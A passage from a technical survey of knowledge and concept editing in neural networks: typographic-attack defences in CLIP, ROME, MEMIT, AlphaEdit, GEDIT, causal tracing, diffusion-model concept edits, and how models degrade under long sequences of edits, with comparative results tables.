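A language model can do some of the search. *From Weights to Concepts* (2026) describes in words 4,096 directions in CLIP's last four layers and has GPT-5-mini rate how closely each relates to backgrounds or locations. It then sets the strength of the closely related ones to zero, though a person still has to decide that backgrounds are spurious.

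### After the "iPod" edit

Later defences against misleading text in pictures target all text rather than one word. *Steering CLIP's vision transformer with sparse autoencoders* (2025) describes two of them. PAINT fine-tunes CLIP on artificial examples and then averages the new weights with the old, while Defense-Prefix keeps the weights unchanged and adds a learned token before the class name.

In *Dyslexify*, Hufe, Venhoff and colleagues (2025) looked for the parts of CLIP that process written words in pictures. In transformer versions of the model, they ranked the attention heads, the units that move information between positions, by how strongly each attends to text. They switched heads off in that order, skipping any that did not help, and stopped before accuracy on ordinary pictures fell by 1%. They switched off at most 10.1% of the heads, and accuracy on ImageNet pictures with misleading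 words rose by up to 22%. On a few other datasets, accuracy fell by slightly more than the 1% limit. For example, one model lost 1.74% on pictures of aircraft.

Switching these heads off makes the model worse at reading, so Hufe and colleagues recommend it for uses in which the risk of manipulation outweighs the value of recognising text. Liu, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Label-Free Localization and Test-Time Suppression of CLIP's Typographic Circuits*, find the reading heads without class labels and redirect their attention away from the picture's contents. This improved accuracy under attack by up to 46.9% and reduced accuracy on ordinary pictures by at most 1%. A second version suppresses a head only when its output is unusually strong compared with its output on text-free pictures, which reduced the loss on ordinary pictures to almost nothing.

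## Rewriting associations in language and text-to-image models

The rank-one formula needs a key, a new value and a record of how the other keys vary. In a picture, the user supplies the key and the new value by marking a region. A sentence has no such region, so adapting the method to language models meant deciding which matrix to treat as the memory, which vector represents the subject and how to find the new value. Kevin Meng, David Bau and colleagues made these decisions in ROME (Rank-One Model Editing), the method presented in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*.

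### ROME: one fact at a time

A transformer keeps one vector $h$ for each token. Each layer adds two things to it: the output of an attention part, which brings in information from earlier tokens, and the output of a feed-forward part, which works on each token separately. Leaving out a normalisation step, the feed-forward part computes

$$m = W_{\text{out}}\,\sigma(W_{\text{in}}h)$$

ROME treats the second matrix, $W_{\text{out}}$, as the memory. The key is the vector that enters it, $\sigma(W_{\text{in}}h)$, and the value is $m$.

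A fact consists of a subject, a relation and an object. For the Burnham edit, the subject is "the United Kingdom", and a suitable prompt is "The prime minister of the United Kingdom is". ROME makes the edit in three steps:

1. Run the model on text that ends with the subject and record the key at the subject's last token, here "Kingdom". Average this over 50 random openings of two to ten tokens, so that the key depends less on what comes before the subject.
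2. Replace the layer's output at that token with a free vector $z$. Without changing any weights, adjust $z$ by gradient descent until the model answers "Andy Burnham". The resulting vector is the new value $v_*$.
3. Write the pair into $W_{\text{out}}$ with the rank-one formula, using Wikipedia text to estimate $C$.

The formula is exact because no non-linearity follows $W_{\text{out}}$ within the layer, so ROME does not need the search that Bau and colleagues used for image layers.

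The second step also includes a KL penalty on the prompt "The United Kingdom is a", to limit changes in the model's predictions about what kind of thing the subject is. This penalty is the only protection for other knowledge about the same subject. The matrix $C$ protects keys that are common on Wikipedia, but questions about the United Kingdom's prime minister and deputy prime minister share a key, so the layer returns the new value for both and later layers have to distinguish them.

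As with MALMEN, an edit does not carry over to reversed questions, because "Andy Burnham holds the office of" has a different subject and so a different key.

*Locating and Editing Factual Associations in Mamba* (2024) shows that the same three steps also work in Mamba, a language model that does not use attention.

### MEMIT: many facts in one update

ROME requires each new key to return its new value exactly. With thousands of edits, those demands can conflict with one another or force large changes to the weights. MEMIT therefore minimises the total squared error on old and new associations together. Let the columns of $K$ be the new keys, and let the columns of $R$ be the gaps between the wanted values and the current ones. The solution is

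$$\Delta = R\,K^\top\big(C_0 + KK^\top\big)^{-1}, \qquad C_0 = \lambda\,\mathbb{E}\big[kk^\top\big]$$

This is MALMEN's formula with $C_0$ in place of $\lambda I$. MALMEN penalises all weight changes equally, while MEMIT penalises each change according to how much it disturbs the layer's output on ordinary text. A typical $\lambda$ is 15,000.

MEMIT also spreads the edit over several layers (3 to 8 in GPT-J). It first finds the vector that the last of these layers should produce for each subject. It then edits the layers in order. The edit to layer 3 closes a sixth of the gap between layer 8's current output and the target vector, the edit to layer 4 closes a fifth of what remains, and so on, until the edit to layer 8 closes the rest. MEMIT recomputes the keys and the gap after each edit, because changing one layer alters the inputs to the next.

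The table gives results for 10,000 factual corrections to GPT-J, as percentages of questions answered correctly.

| Method | Edited facts | Paraphrases | Unrelated facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited model | 26.4 | 25.8 | 27.0 |
| Fine-tuning with weight decay | 69.6 | 64.8 | 24.1 |
| MEND | 19.4 | 18.6 | 22.4 |
| ROME, one edit after another | 21.0 | 19.6 | 0.9 |
| MEMIT | 96.7 | 89.7 | 26.6 |

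ROME worked well for up to 10 edits but was already deteriorating at 32. With only a few edits, its changes carried over to paraphrases better than MEMIT's did, an advantage that *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer* attributes to ROME's exact constraint.

The unrelated facts in this test were random, and edits did more damage to facts about similar subjects. CounterFact, the dataset of false statements, includes prompts about similar subjects whose answers should not change. For example, if an edit makes Danielle Darrieux a native speaker of English, Montesquieu should remain a native speaker of French. After 10,000 such edits, GPT-J ranked the true answer above the false one for 73.7% of these prompts, down from 83.5%.

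### AlphaEdit: forbidding some directions

MEMIT discourages changes that disturb ordinary keys, but a large enough gap $R$ can still outweigh the penalty. AlphaEdit instead forbids changes along the directions that those keys use. It finds the main directions of variation in a sample of keys, discards those in which the sample varies appreciably, and builds a matrix $P$ that projects onto the rest. The update for the first batch of edits is

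$$\Delta = R\,K^\top P\,\big(KK^\top P + \mu I\big)^{-1}$$

If a preserved key $k_0$ lies entirely in the discarded directions, $Pk_0 = 0$ and its output does not change. The term $\mu I$ limits the size of the update. For later batches, AlphaEdit adds the keys of earlier edits inside the brackets, which protects those edits too.

In the earlier example with two-dimensional keys, the snowy road was $(1, 0)$ and the ski slope was $(0.6, 0.8)$. The rank-one update leaked 8% of the road's intended change to the ski slope. If $P$ removes the ski slope's direction, a full correction to the road is proportional to $(1, -0.75)$ and the leak is zero. The key at right angles to the ski slope now receives 125% of the change, up from 119%. Editing the ski slope would be impossible, because $P$ removes its entire key. Real keys often overlap heavily with the protected directions, so users loosen the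 projection in practice.

### A common form for the three updates

In November 2026, Bingqing Liu and colleagues showed in *Editing Large Language Models with Geometry-Aware Regularization* that all three methods move the layer's output for an edited key by a fraction of the intended change $r$:

$$\Delta k = \frac{E}{1 + E}\,r$$

They call $E$ the *editability* of the key. The methods differ in how they define it:

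| Method | Editability of key $k$ |
|---|---|
| MEMIT | $k^\top C^{-1}k\,/\,\mu$ |
| ROME, with a tolerance $a$ | $k^\top C^{-1}k\,/\,(\mu a)$ |
| AlphaEdit | $k^\top P k\,/\,\mu$ |

Here $C$ is the second-moment matrix of the sample keys and $\mu$ is the strength of the penalty. As the tolerance $a$ shrinks to zero, $E$ grows without limit and the fraction approaches 1, which gives the original ROME update. For a single fact, MEMIT's update is ROME's multiplied by $E/(1+E)$. In the example, $k^\top C^{-1}k$ for the snowy road is about 6.7, so MEMIT makes 87% of the correction at $\mu = 1$ and 40% at $\mu = 10$.

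Because of the differing definitions, $\mu$ multiplies a different quantity in each method, which also explains why the default penalty is 10 for AlphaEdit and 15,000 for MEMIT.

Editability is low when a key lies along directions that ordinary keys use heavily. Across 10,000 CounterFact edits, those with low editability tended to fail but did little damage, while those with high editability tended to succeed but disturbed neighbouring facts more. A single penalty therefore suits few edits well. A penalty of 15,000 was too strong for Llama-3-8B, where many edits failed, and too weak for GPT-J, where edits disturbed neighbouring facts.

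### GEDIT's two additions

Bingqing Liu and colleagues' own editor, GEDIT, first protects a core subspace completely. It ranks the directions of the sample keys by how much the keys vary along them and protects the top ones, up to a chosen share of the total variation. In Llama-3-8B, a key has 14,336 entries. Protecting 90% of the variation takes 9,104 directions and leaves 5,232 for edits. With the columns of $M$ spanning the permitted directions, the update is

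$$\Delta = R\,K^\top M\Big[M^\top\big(KK^\top + \mu \bar D\big)M\Big]^{-1}M^\top$$

The matrix $\bar D$ holds the sample's average key and its leftover variation. AlphaEdit penalises all permitted directions equally, whereas GEDIT penalises a permitted direction more if ordinary keys have components along it.

The other addition is a penalty that adapts to each edit. The user chooses a target editability $c$, and GEDIT sets $\mu$ so that every edit reaches it, so harder edits get weaker penalties. At $c = 2$, every edit makes two thirds of its intended change in a layer. The proof covers only one edit at a time, because edits in the same batch can interfere with each other.

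### The test of 10,000 edits in a row

Bingqing Liu and colleagues applied 10,000 CounterFact edits in sequence, each to the weights left by the previous edit. They counted an edit as successful only if the new answer was the model's most probable one. They added protection for earlier edits to every direct-rewriting method, because without it such methods usually ruin a model within a few hundred edits.

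The core subspace was also added to three existing methods to isolate its effect. EMMET extends ROME to several facts at once, and HSE is a version of MEMIT that protects earlier edits. The figures are percentages.

| Method | GPT-J: edits | GPT-J: neighbours | Llama-3-8B: edits | Llama-3-8B: neighbours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EMMET | 54.6 | 3.1 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| EMMET with protected core | 76.4 | 4.3 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
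| HSE | 26.7 | 2.4 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| HSE with protected core | 71.7 | 4.7 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| AlphaEdit | 83.7 | 3.6 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| AlphaEdit with protected core | 85.4 | 4.2 | 77.8 | 10.1 |

On Llama-3-8B, the protected core prevented AlphaEdit from collapsing, but only delayed EMMET's collapse from 2,000 to 4,000 edits and HSE's from 7,000 to 10,000. The adaptive penalty prevented both EMMET and HSE from collapsing on the same model, but only delayed AlphaEdit's collapse from 2,000 to 5,000 edits. On GPT-J, the penalty raised HSE's success to 78.1%.

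Locality was poor even where the edits held. The unedited GPT-J answered 14.3% of the neighbouring prompts correctly under this strict scoring, so the best result in the table, 4.7%, is a loss of two thirds. GEDIT itself faces the same trade-off, as its results on Llama-3-8B with various fixed penalties show:

| Penalty $\mu$ | Edits | Paraphrases | Neighbours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 66.1% | 41.2% | 3.9% |
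| 10,000 | 72.8% | 60.9% | 5.2% |
| 15,000 | 76.3% | 61.5% | 7.4% |
| 20,000 | 71.1% | 58.1% | 9.0% |
| 50,000 | 38.6% | 27.4% | 16.7% |

The unedited model scores about 21% on neighbours, so even the strongest penalty, which blocks most of the edits, does not preserve all the neighbours. The weakest penalty did worse than the middle one on every measure, presumably because it lets each edit disturb the earlier ones too much. Bingqing Liu and colleagues report that the adaptive penalty outperformed the best fixed one. But GEDIT still needs tuning, since changing the protected share from 90% to 85% or 95% lowered edit success on GPT-J by about 10 points.

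These differences matter much less to an operator who has only one wrong answer to correct. When each edit started from a fresh copy of Llama-3-8B, ROME and GEDIT both succeeded 99.9% of the time and AlphaEdit 96.5%. Accuracy on neighbours stayed between 21.2% and 21.7%. The average probability of the right answer on those neighbours fell by 5.3 percentage points with ROME, 3.0 with AlphaEdit and 1.0 with GEDIT, but even ROME's larger drop rarely changed an answer.

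### Does locating a fact show where to edit it?

ROME and its successors belong to a family called *locate-then-edit*, because they first look for the place where the model recalls a fact. The evidence for that place comes from *causal tracing*, which runs the model on the same prompt three times:

1. Run it normally, on a prompt such as "The Space Needle is in downtown", and store all the internal vectors.
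2. Add noise to the subject's tokens, so that the model becomes less likely to answer "Seattle".
3. Keep the noise, but restore one stored vector at one token and layer. See how much of the probability of "Seattle" returns.

Across 1,000 factual statements for GPT-2 XL to complete, noise lowered the probability of the right answer by an average of 18.6 percentage points. Restoring the vector at the subject's last token in layer 15 brought back 8.7 points. Restoring only a feed-forward output at that token brought back up to 6.6 points, compared with 1.6 for an attention output. When Meng and colleagues restored early vectors but held the later feed-forward outputs at their noisy values, most of the recovery disappeared. They concluded that feed-forward parts in the middle layers retrieve facts about a subject as the model processes the subject's name, and treated ROME's success as a test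 of this idea.

That success is weaker evidence than it seems. In *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) found that tracing scores often correlated poorly with edit success. The choice of layer predicted an edit's success better than the layer's tracing score did. One explanation is that every layer adds its output to a running total, so an edit to a layer that had no part in recalling an old fact can still outweigh that fact, as long as later layers use the addition. Tracing may therefore correctly locate recall and still be a poor guide to which layer to edit.

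Researchers still relied on tracing to choose where to edit. *Representation Shattering in Transformers* (2024), for instance, traced facts in a two-layer toy model, found higher scores for the first layer's feed-forward part, and made its edits there.

Datta, Liu and Chhabra (2026), in *Golden Layers and Where to Find Them*, tested whether each fact needs to be edited at its own layer. Using a more stable version of ROME, they tried every layer for every edit and compared the best layer for each edit with the best single layer for the whole dataset. On GPT-2 XL and short factual questions, the single layer scored 99.9% and the individually chosen layers 100%. The gaps were largest on biographical text, where the single layer scored 82.6% on GPT-2 XL and 85.4% on Gemma-3-12B, and the individually chosen layers scored 89.0% and 93.0%. The layer chosen by tracing scored only 68.9% and 68.2%.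 The best layers differed between models but were fairly stable across datasets. A layer chosen on a tenth of a dataset usually did about as well on the rest as the best layer for that remaining data.

Trying every layer is slow, so Datta and colleagues estimate the best one from gradients. For each query $Q_i$ in a sample, they compute the gradient of the loss for the old answer $A_i$ and for the new answer $A'_i$, and score layer $\ell$ by

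$$\sum_i \nabla_{\theta_\ell}L(Q_i, A_i)^\top\,\nabla_{\theta_\ell}L(Q_i, A'_i)$$

A high score means the same changes to the layer's weights affect both answers. The method was about 30 to 60 times faster than trying every layer.

The choice of layer matters more in some models than in others. On short factual questions, editing the layer chosen by the gradient method achieved 98.5% edit success on GPT-2 XL, compared with an average of 85.4% for three random layers. On Llama-2-7B, the figures were 96.3% and 95.8%. Tracing did badly on some datasets, but the gradient method's overall score on GPT-2 XL was only about 2% higher than tracing's on average. An operator can reasonably use tracing for a first guess, but should test a few other layers on sample edits before relying on it.

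### Editing a concept in a language model

A factual edit changes one property of one subject, but changing the definition of a concept should affect every question about what belongs to it. If an operator redefines "planet" to include dwarf planets, the model should change its answers about Pluto, Eris and the number of planets. ROME would store the new definition under the key for "planet", and a question about Eris that doesn't contain the word might not activate that key.

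Wang, Mao and colleagues (2024) tested such edits in *Editing Conceptual Knowledge for Large Language Models*. Their benchmark, ConceptEdit, measures how replacing a concept's definition affects the model's knowledge of both the definition and particular instances of the concept. Existing editors could change definitions to some extent, but they could also distort the model's knowledge of the instances, which a test of the definition alone would miss.

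### Remapping and removing concepts in text-to-image models

Concept edits are more direct in text-to-image models such as Stable Diffusion. A text encoder turns the prompt into one vector per token, and the image network receives these vectors through its cross-attention layers. Each of these layers multiplies the text vectors by two matrices, and each matrix can serve as a memory whose key is the text vector. The user can find the new value without optimisation by running a different prompt through the same matrix.

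Orgad, Kawar and Belinkov (2023) introduced this approach as TIME, in *Editing Implicit Assumptions in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*. To make roses blue by default, TIME changes the matrices so that their outputs for the words in "a pack of roses" are close to their original outputs for the matching words in "a pack of blue roses". It minimises the squared error on those words plus $\lambda\|W' - W\|^2$, which leads to the formula that MALMEN uses to merge its updates. Each edit takes less than a second and changes 2.2% of the model's weights. In tests on 147 pairs of prompts, the edits carried over to related prompts and had little effect on unrelated pictures.

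This penalty on the size of the change contains no information about which other concepts need protection. *Unified Concept Editing in Diffusion Models* (Gandikota, Orgad and colleagues, 2023) adds a list of concepts to preserve and penalises changes to their outputs. With the listed text vectors as the columns of $K_0$, the update becomes

$$\Delta = R\,K^\top\big(KK^\top + K_0K_0^\top\big)^{-1}$$

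which is MEMIT's formula with a chosen list in place of Wikipedia. Suppose the edited concept has the key $(1, 0)$ and a neighbour has the key $(0.6, 0.8)$. With $\lambda = 0.1$, TIME makes 91% of the intended change to the concept but also 55% of it to the neighbour. Adding the neighbour to the list, and keeping the small penalty so that the inverse exists, gives 87% and 7%.

To remove a concept, the user maps it to something generic. For example, the matrices can return the output for "art" when the prompt contains an artist's name. Gandikota and colleagues used the same formula to remove styles, block offensive content and balance the genders shown for different professions, all in one update. The edit may also weaken the styles of similar artists whom the user didn't list to preserve. Removal changes only how the network processes the prompt. The weights that generate the style remain,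 so a prompt that describes the style without naming the artist may still produce it.

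## Collateral damage as edits accumulate

ROME can make one edit to Llama-3-8B and leave neighbouring facts almost unchanged. But after 50 ROME edits in a row, a slightly newer version of the model answers almost no questions correctly, whether or not they concern an edited fact. Anyone who corrects errors as users report them needs to know how soon this happens and which methods avoid it.

### How small changes add up

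Direct rewriting tends to enlarge the weight matrix it edits. Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Norm Anchors Make Model Edits Last*, explain why, using the rank-one formula with $C$ set to the identity matrix:

$$W' = W + \frac{(v_{\text{new}} - v_{\text{old}})\,k^\top}{\|k\|^2}$$

The part of $W$ that acts on the key $k$ is $v_{\text{old}}k^\top/\|k\|^2$. The edit swaps this for $v_{\text{new}}k^\top/\|k\|^2$ and leaves the rest of the matrix alone, so the sum of the squared weights changes by

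$$\|W'\|^2 - \|W\|^2 = \frac{\|v_{\text{new}}\|^2 - \|v_{\text{old}}\|^2}{\|k\|^2}$$

The matrix grows whenever the new value is longer than the old one, which it usually is. Liu and colleagues found that the squared lengths of both the old and new values rise with $\|W\|^2$, but the new value's rises faster. A larger matrix therefore produces longer new values, which enlarge the matrix further, so it grows roughly exponentially. If each edit raised $\|W\|^2$ by 0.1%, the norm would reach 1.6 times its original size after 1,000 edits and 12 times after 5,000. Limiting the size of each correction doesn't stop this, because the correction starts from an old value that is also growing.

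*Lifelong Knowledge Editing requires Better Regularization* (2025) measured the norms of the edited matrices in Llama-3-8B over sequences of up to 10,000 edits. The norms increased with every edit, rising to more than ten times their original size under MEMIT and about twice under AlphaEdit. *Norm Growth and Stability Challenges in Localized Sequential Knowledge Editing* (2025) found that norms also grew under all four methods it tested on GPT-2 XL, and that scores on other tasks fell.

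Liu and colleagues also tested the effect of limiting the norm's growth, since growth and damage occurring together doesn't prove that growth causes the damage. They rescaled each new value to the length typical of the unedited model, keeping its direction. The norm then stayed near its original size, average edit success in long sequences rose from 51.9% to 89.3%, and models could take more than four times as many edits before degrading.

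Overlapping keys cause a second kind of damage, because an edit to one key also changes the outputs for others. Suppose every edit shifts some unrelated output by 1% of its length. After 1,000 edits, the output moves by about 32% of its length if the shifts point in random directions, and by ten times its length if they all point the same way. *Perturbation-Restrained Sequential Model Editing* (2024) attributes the loss of general abilities to mismatches of this kind between old keys and their values. *Spectral Characterization and Mitigation of Sequential Knowledge Editing Collapse* (2026) locates the harmful interference in the directions that the weight matrix amplifies most, and reports that protecting them also slows the growth in norm.

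The statistics behind the formulas can also become outdated. ROME, MEMIT and AlphaEdit all measure the variation in keys only once, on the original model. If an editor changes only one layer's output matrix, the keys entering that matrix stay the same, so the measurement remains valid. MEMIT and AlphaEdit change several layers, so each edit to an early layer alters the keys that reach the later ones. Liu and colleagues recorded a layer's vectors for 1,000 factual prompts unrelated to the edits. After 100 MEMIT edits, the vectors' average had moved and their spread had grown, and after 500 the shift was much larger. The layers above then receive inputs unlike those they handled in training. AlphaEdit's projection and the protected core of GEDIT, from *Editing Large Language Models with Geometry-Aware Regularization*, slow the damage but do not stop it.

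### The warnings of 2024

Researchers had documented the damage by 2024. In *Model Editing Harms General Abilities of Large Language Models*, Gu, Xu and colleagues reported that edits which improved factual accuracy often weakened reasoning and question answering. Gupta, Rao and Anumanchipalli described both gradual and catastrophic forgetting in *Model Editing at Scale Leads to Gradual and Catastrophic Forgetting*. Yang, Sun and colleagues showed in *The Butterfly Effect of Model Editing* that a few edits could make a model collapse, and in a later paper they traced ROME's collapses to overly large updates.

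Ren, Song and colleagues (June 2026) review this work in *Revisiting Parameter-Based Knowledge Editing in Large Language Models*. They argue that it lacked a common explanation and a common test, and they offer both.

### A theory of fragile directions

The theory concerns the vectors inside a model. Ren and colleagues recorded a layer's vectors for 100,000 texts, subtracted the average and found the principal directions of variation. If direction $k$ has singular value $\sigma_k$ and there are $n$ texts, the vectors typically vary by $\sigma_k/\sqrt{n}$ along it. When an edit shifts a vector by $c_k$ in that direction, the relative change is

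$$R_k = \frac{\sqrt{n}\,|c_k|}{\sigma_k}$$

In layer 5 of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the largest singular value is 194 and the smallest is about $3.4 \times 10^{-6}$, so the typical variation is 0.6 in the strongest direction and about $10^{-8}$ in the weakest. A shift of $10^{-6}$ is negligible in the strongest direction but more than 90 times the typical variation in the weakest. If successive edits push in the same direction, $R_k$ grows in proportion to the number of edits.

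The argument assumes that the vectors vary very unevenly across directions, that a single edit is small enough for a linear approximation, and that the principal directions stay fixed over a short run of edits. Ren and colleagues found strong evidence for the first assumption and reasonable evidence for the second in most layers of decoder-only models such as Llama. The third fails quickly for the weak directions, which are the ones that matter to the theory. They argue that drifting directions would make the damage worse than predicted, and call the framework a falsifiable hypothesis rather than a conclusive theory.

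The hardest step in the argument is linking relative change to bad behaviour. The next layer responds to the absolute size of a shift, so a huge relative change in a direction the model barely uses could be harmless. Ren and colleagues support the link with correlations across different numbers of edits. The correlation between $R_k$ and edit success was −0.96 for MEMIT and −0.86 for ROME, but only −0.20 for AlphaEdit. Since damage and $R_k$ both tend to rise as edits accumulate, the strong correlations would appear even if neither caused the other.

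One of the measurements also looks doubtful. A single edit by ROME, MEMIT or AlphaEdit reportedly pushed $R_k$ above 1 in nearly all of the 4,096 directions, in almost every measured layer. Yet the average shift was the same to two decimal places for all three methods in every measured layer from 10 to 30. Three different algorithms are unlikely to match so closely, so the figures may reflect something other than the edits.

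### From one edit to a full dataset

The experiments are useful whether or not the theory is right. Ren and colleagues edited Llama-2-7B-Chat, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, Mistral-7B-Instruct and DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, which is trained to reason before answering. They also checked some results on Llama-2-13B and Qwen3-14B. Each model generated free-form answers, and another language model judged whether they matched the target answers. Its judgments matched people's in 96% of 250 sampled cases.

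The table shows the percentage of zsRE edits that held on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The column for 100 edits gives the range across two groups of facts tested separately, those the model was confident about and those it was not. "All" means the whole dataset of more than 1,000 facts.

| Method | 1 edit | 10 | 50 | 100 | 500 | 1,000 | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaEdit | 83 | 83 | 83 | 79–84 | 80 | 74 | 69 |
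| MEMIT | 79 | 74 | 75 | 62–70 | 71 | 0 | 0 |
| ROME | 80 | 73 | 2 | 0–6 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| MEND | 18 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

MEMIT's collapse is the most worrying for an operator, because it would have been hard to predict from the scores at 500 edits that they would collapse completely by 1,000. AlphaEdit declined slowly on this model but failed almost completely in long sequences on Llama-2-7B-Chat and Mistral. Larger models were no safer, and on Qwen3-14B ROME's success rate fell from 68.5% for single edits to 0.1% for the full sequence.

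Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's accuracy on unrelated questions also fell, from 14.3% before editing to 8.4% after AlphaEdit's full sequence of edits. Only 20.7% of unrelated outputs stayed the same word for word after one AlphaEdit edit, and only 1.3% did after the full sequence. Some of these changes may be harmless rewording, since an output could run to 50 tokens.

The next table gives the reasoning model's average score on five mathematics benchmarks.

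| Method | Before editing | After 10 edits | After 100 edits |
|---|---|---|---|
| ROME | 53.5 | 50.7 | 0.0 |
| MEND | 53.5 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| AlphaEdit | 53.5 | 53.9 | 53.1 |

Early damage may not show up in an average. After ten ROME edits, the same model's score on GPQA-Diamond, a set of hard science questions, had already dropped from 28.8% to 18.7%.

AlphaEdit preserved the model's mathematical ability, but only 46% of its edits on this model still held after the full sequence. A model can also abandon an edit while reasoning. When asked for the father of Eteocles, a figure from Greek myth, one edited model first gave the inserted answer, "Dagobert", then rejected it and settled on Clovis I, which is also wrong.

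News events were even harder to edit into a model. Ren and colleagues used GPT-4o to split each event into separate facts, so one event needed several edits. After they applied the edits with AlphaEdit, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's accuracy on unrelated questions fell from 56.7% to 20.0%.

Ren and colleagues conclude that methods which change the weights consistently damage core abilities, though AlphaEdit's mathematics scores are an exception. The study leaves out the strongest known form of fine-tuning. Its fine-tuning baselines finished each edit before starting the next, which greatly affects the results.

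### One edit at a time, or all in rotation

Most editing papers fine-tune *depth-first*, finishing each edit before starting the next. Ordinary training is *breadth-first*: it cycles through the whole set many times.

The two-input layer from the section on MEND shows the difference. One edit must raise the output by 1 for the input $(1, 0)$, and another must lower it by 1 for $(0.6, 0.8)$. Depth-first training fits the first edit by adding $(1, 0)$ to the weights. This also raises the output for the second input by 0.6, so the second edit has to lower it by 1.6, which adds $(-0.96, -1.28)$ to the weights. The output for the first input is now only 0.04 above its original value. A second pass over both edits raises that increase to 0.65, and a third raises it to 0.88. With further passes, the total weight change converges to $(1, -2)$, the same change that MALMEN's least-squares step gives.

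Yang and colleagues tested this on real models in *Fine-tuning Done Right in Model Editing*. They changed only the order and still trained on one example at a time. The table shows the percentage of zsRE edits that held.

| Method | Llama-3-8B: depth-first | Llama-3-8B: breadth-first | Mistral-7B: depth-first | Mistral-7B: breadth-first | Qwen2.5-7B: depth-first | Qwen2.5-7B: breadth-first |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
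| FT-M | 75.3 | 99.7 | 41.1 | 100.0 | 58.7 | 99.8 |
| AdaLoRA | 3.8 | 90.5 | 2.5 | 88.5 | 3.4 | 90.6 |
| RoseLoRA | 0.3 | 1.0 | 0.2 | 4.1 | 0.0 | 0.4 |
| FT-L | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.1 | 0.1 |

FT-M fine-tunes part of one layer on the full answer. AdaLoRA and RoseLoRA train low-rank updates, but RoseLoRA's are also so sparse that it learns almost nothing in either order. FT-L is the usual implementation of Zhu and colleagues' $L_\infty$ limit, but it trains on only the last token of the answer. This explains its failure better than the limit does.

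To measure how much later edits overwrite earlier ones, Yang and colleagues divided 1,000 edits to Llama-3-8B into five groups. After depth-first training, the model retained 96% of the edits in the last group but only 51% of those in the first. After five breadth-first passes, it retained between 97% and 99% of the edits in each group.

Changing the order helped general abilities much less. After editing with FT-M, Llama-3-8B averaged 28.3 on five general benchmarks with depth-first training and 39.3 with breadth-first training, compared with 57.3 before editing. On Mistral, breadth-first training lowered the score slightly. Larger batches prevented much of this damage, because averaging the gradients of many edits gives steadier steps, but the corrections carried over to paraphrases somewhat less well.

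The remaining improvement came from choosing where to tune. Almost any of the 160 locations tried in Llama-3-8B could learn the edits, so the location was chosen mainly by how well general abilities survived. The resulting method, LocFT-BF, tunes a single matrix in Llama and Qwen and one whole layer in Mistral. On Qwen2.5-72B, it made 100,000 edits with 99.8% success, and the model's general-ability score fell only from 64.8 to 62.5. Success on paraphrases was much lower, at 57.6%.

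### The families on the same edits

Yang and colleagues also ran direct rewriting, a learned editor and their own fine-tuning method on the same 3,000 zsRE edits. The table gives the percentage of edits that held and the average score on general benchmarks.

| Method | Llama-3-8B: edits | Llama-3-8B: general | Mistral-7B: edits | Mistral-7B: general | Qwen2.5-7B: edits | Qwen2.5-7B: general |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
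| Unedited model | – | 57.3 | – | 44.8 | – | 58.5 |
| MEMIT | 26.2 | 25.7 | 24.3 | 18.1 | 39.6 | 47.9 |
| AlphaEdit | 64.5 | 54.7 | 3.3 | 15.1 | 2.7 | 16.3 |
| RLEdit | 66.7 | 57.4 | 26.1 | 21.3 | 54.6 | 60.7 |
| LocFT-BF | 99.0 | 57.0 | 98.9 | 42.7 | 98.9 | 59.1 |

LocFT-BF is the only method in the comparison that worked on all three models. But the comparison used general benchmarks instead of measuring locality, which is whether edits leave other answers unchanged. An edited model can still solve school math problems while giving new answers to thousands of unrelated factual questions.

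*KLOD* provides the missing measure. The next table gives its results after 3,000 CounterFact edits to Llama-3-8B-Instruct. Its tests give the model the correct earlier tokens of each answer, which inflates the success scores.

| Method | Edits | Paraphrases | Locality | General |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited model | 0.9 | 1.2 | 100.0 | 62.1 |
| AlphaEdit | 80.3 | 59.4 | 15.8 | 25.5 |
| UltraEdit | 35.9 | 18.8 | 6.4 | 60.8 |
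| LocFT-BF | 99.8 | 55.8 | 1.9 | 41.9 |
| KLOD | 99.7 | 47.4 | 44.8 | 60.8 |

LocFT-BF learned nearly every edit but also changed nearly every unrelated prediction. It preserved far more unrelated predictions on zsRE, where locality was 51.2%. The two papers also report different effects of CounterFact edits on this model's general abilities. In the *KLOD* tests, the model lost 20 points after editing with LocFT-BF, while Yang and colleagues had found almost no loss.

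KLOD keeps breadth-first training but replaces the loss with a function-space constraint that needs no locality data. It stops raising the wanted token's probability once that reaches 0.85. It also penalises changes in the relative probabilities of all the other tokens, and any change in the model's predictions within the prompt. For example, if each name is one token, a model might give Starmer 0.60, Sunak 0.30 and Burnham 0.02 when the wanted answer is Burnham. An ordinary KL penalty would resist the correction. KLOD's penalty is zero if Burnham rises to 0.85 and Starmer and Sunak shrink in proportion, to about 0.09 and 0.05. KLOD preserved far more unrelated answers than LocFT-BF, though more than half of the unrelated answers still changed.

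Liu and colleagues compared all three families of methods on long sequences of single edits. On CounterFact, they measured how often the model gave the preferred answer a higher probability than the competing answer, so random guessing would score about 50%. The figures are for Llama-3-8B.

| Method | Edits | Neighbouring facts |
|---|---|---|
| Unedited model | 7.2 | 89.8 |
| Fine-tuning | 68.7 | 40.9 |
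| RLEdit | 65.4 | 47.9 |
| MEMIT | 51.0 | 49.1 |
| AlphaEdit | 66.3 | 50.0 |
| MEMIT's scores if the model guessed | 50 | 50 |

MEMIT had reduced the model to chance performance, and no family scored above chance on the neighbours. With Liu and colleagues' proposed rescaled values, edit success reached 98.0% and the score on neighbours reached 60.4%, still a large drop from 89.8%.

Rankings from any one paper deserve caution. After zsRE edits to Qwen2.5-7B, AlphaEdit's success rate was 2.7% in tests by Yang and colleagues, 42.8% in *KLOD* and 97.3% in tests by Liu and colleagues. These tests differ in scoring and in settings, to which AlphaEdit is sensitive. When Ren and colleagues raised its size penalty from 1 to 10 on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, its success rate over the full zsRE sequence rose from 37.2% to 66.7%.

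### What the order of training changes

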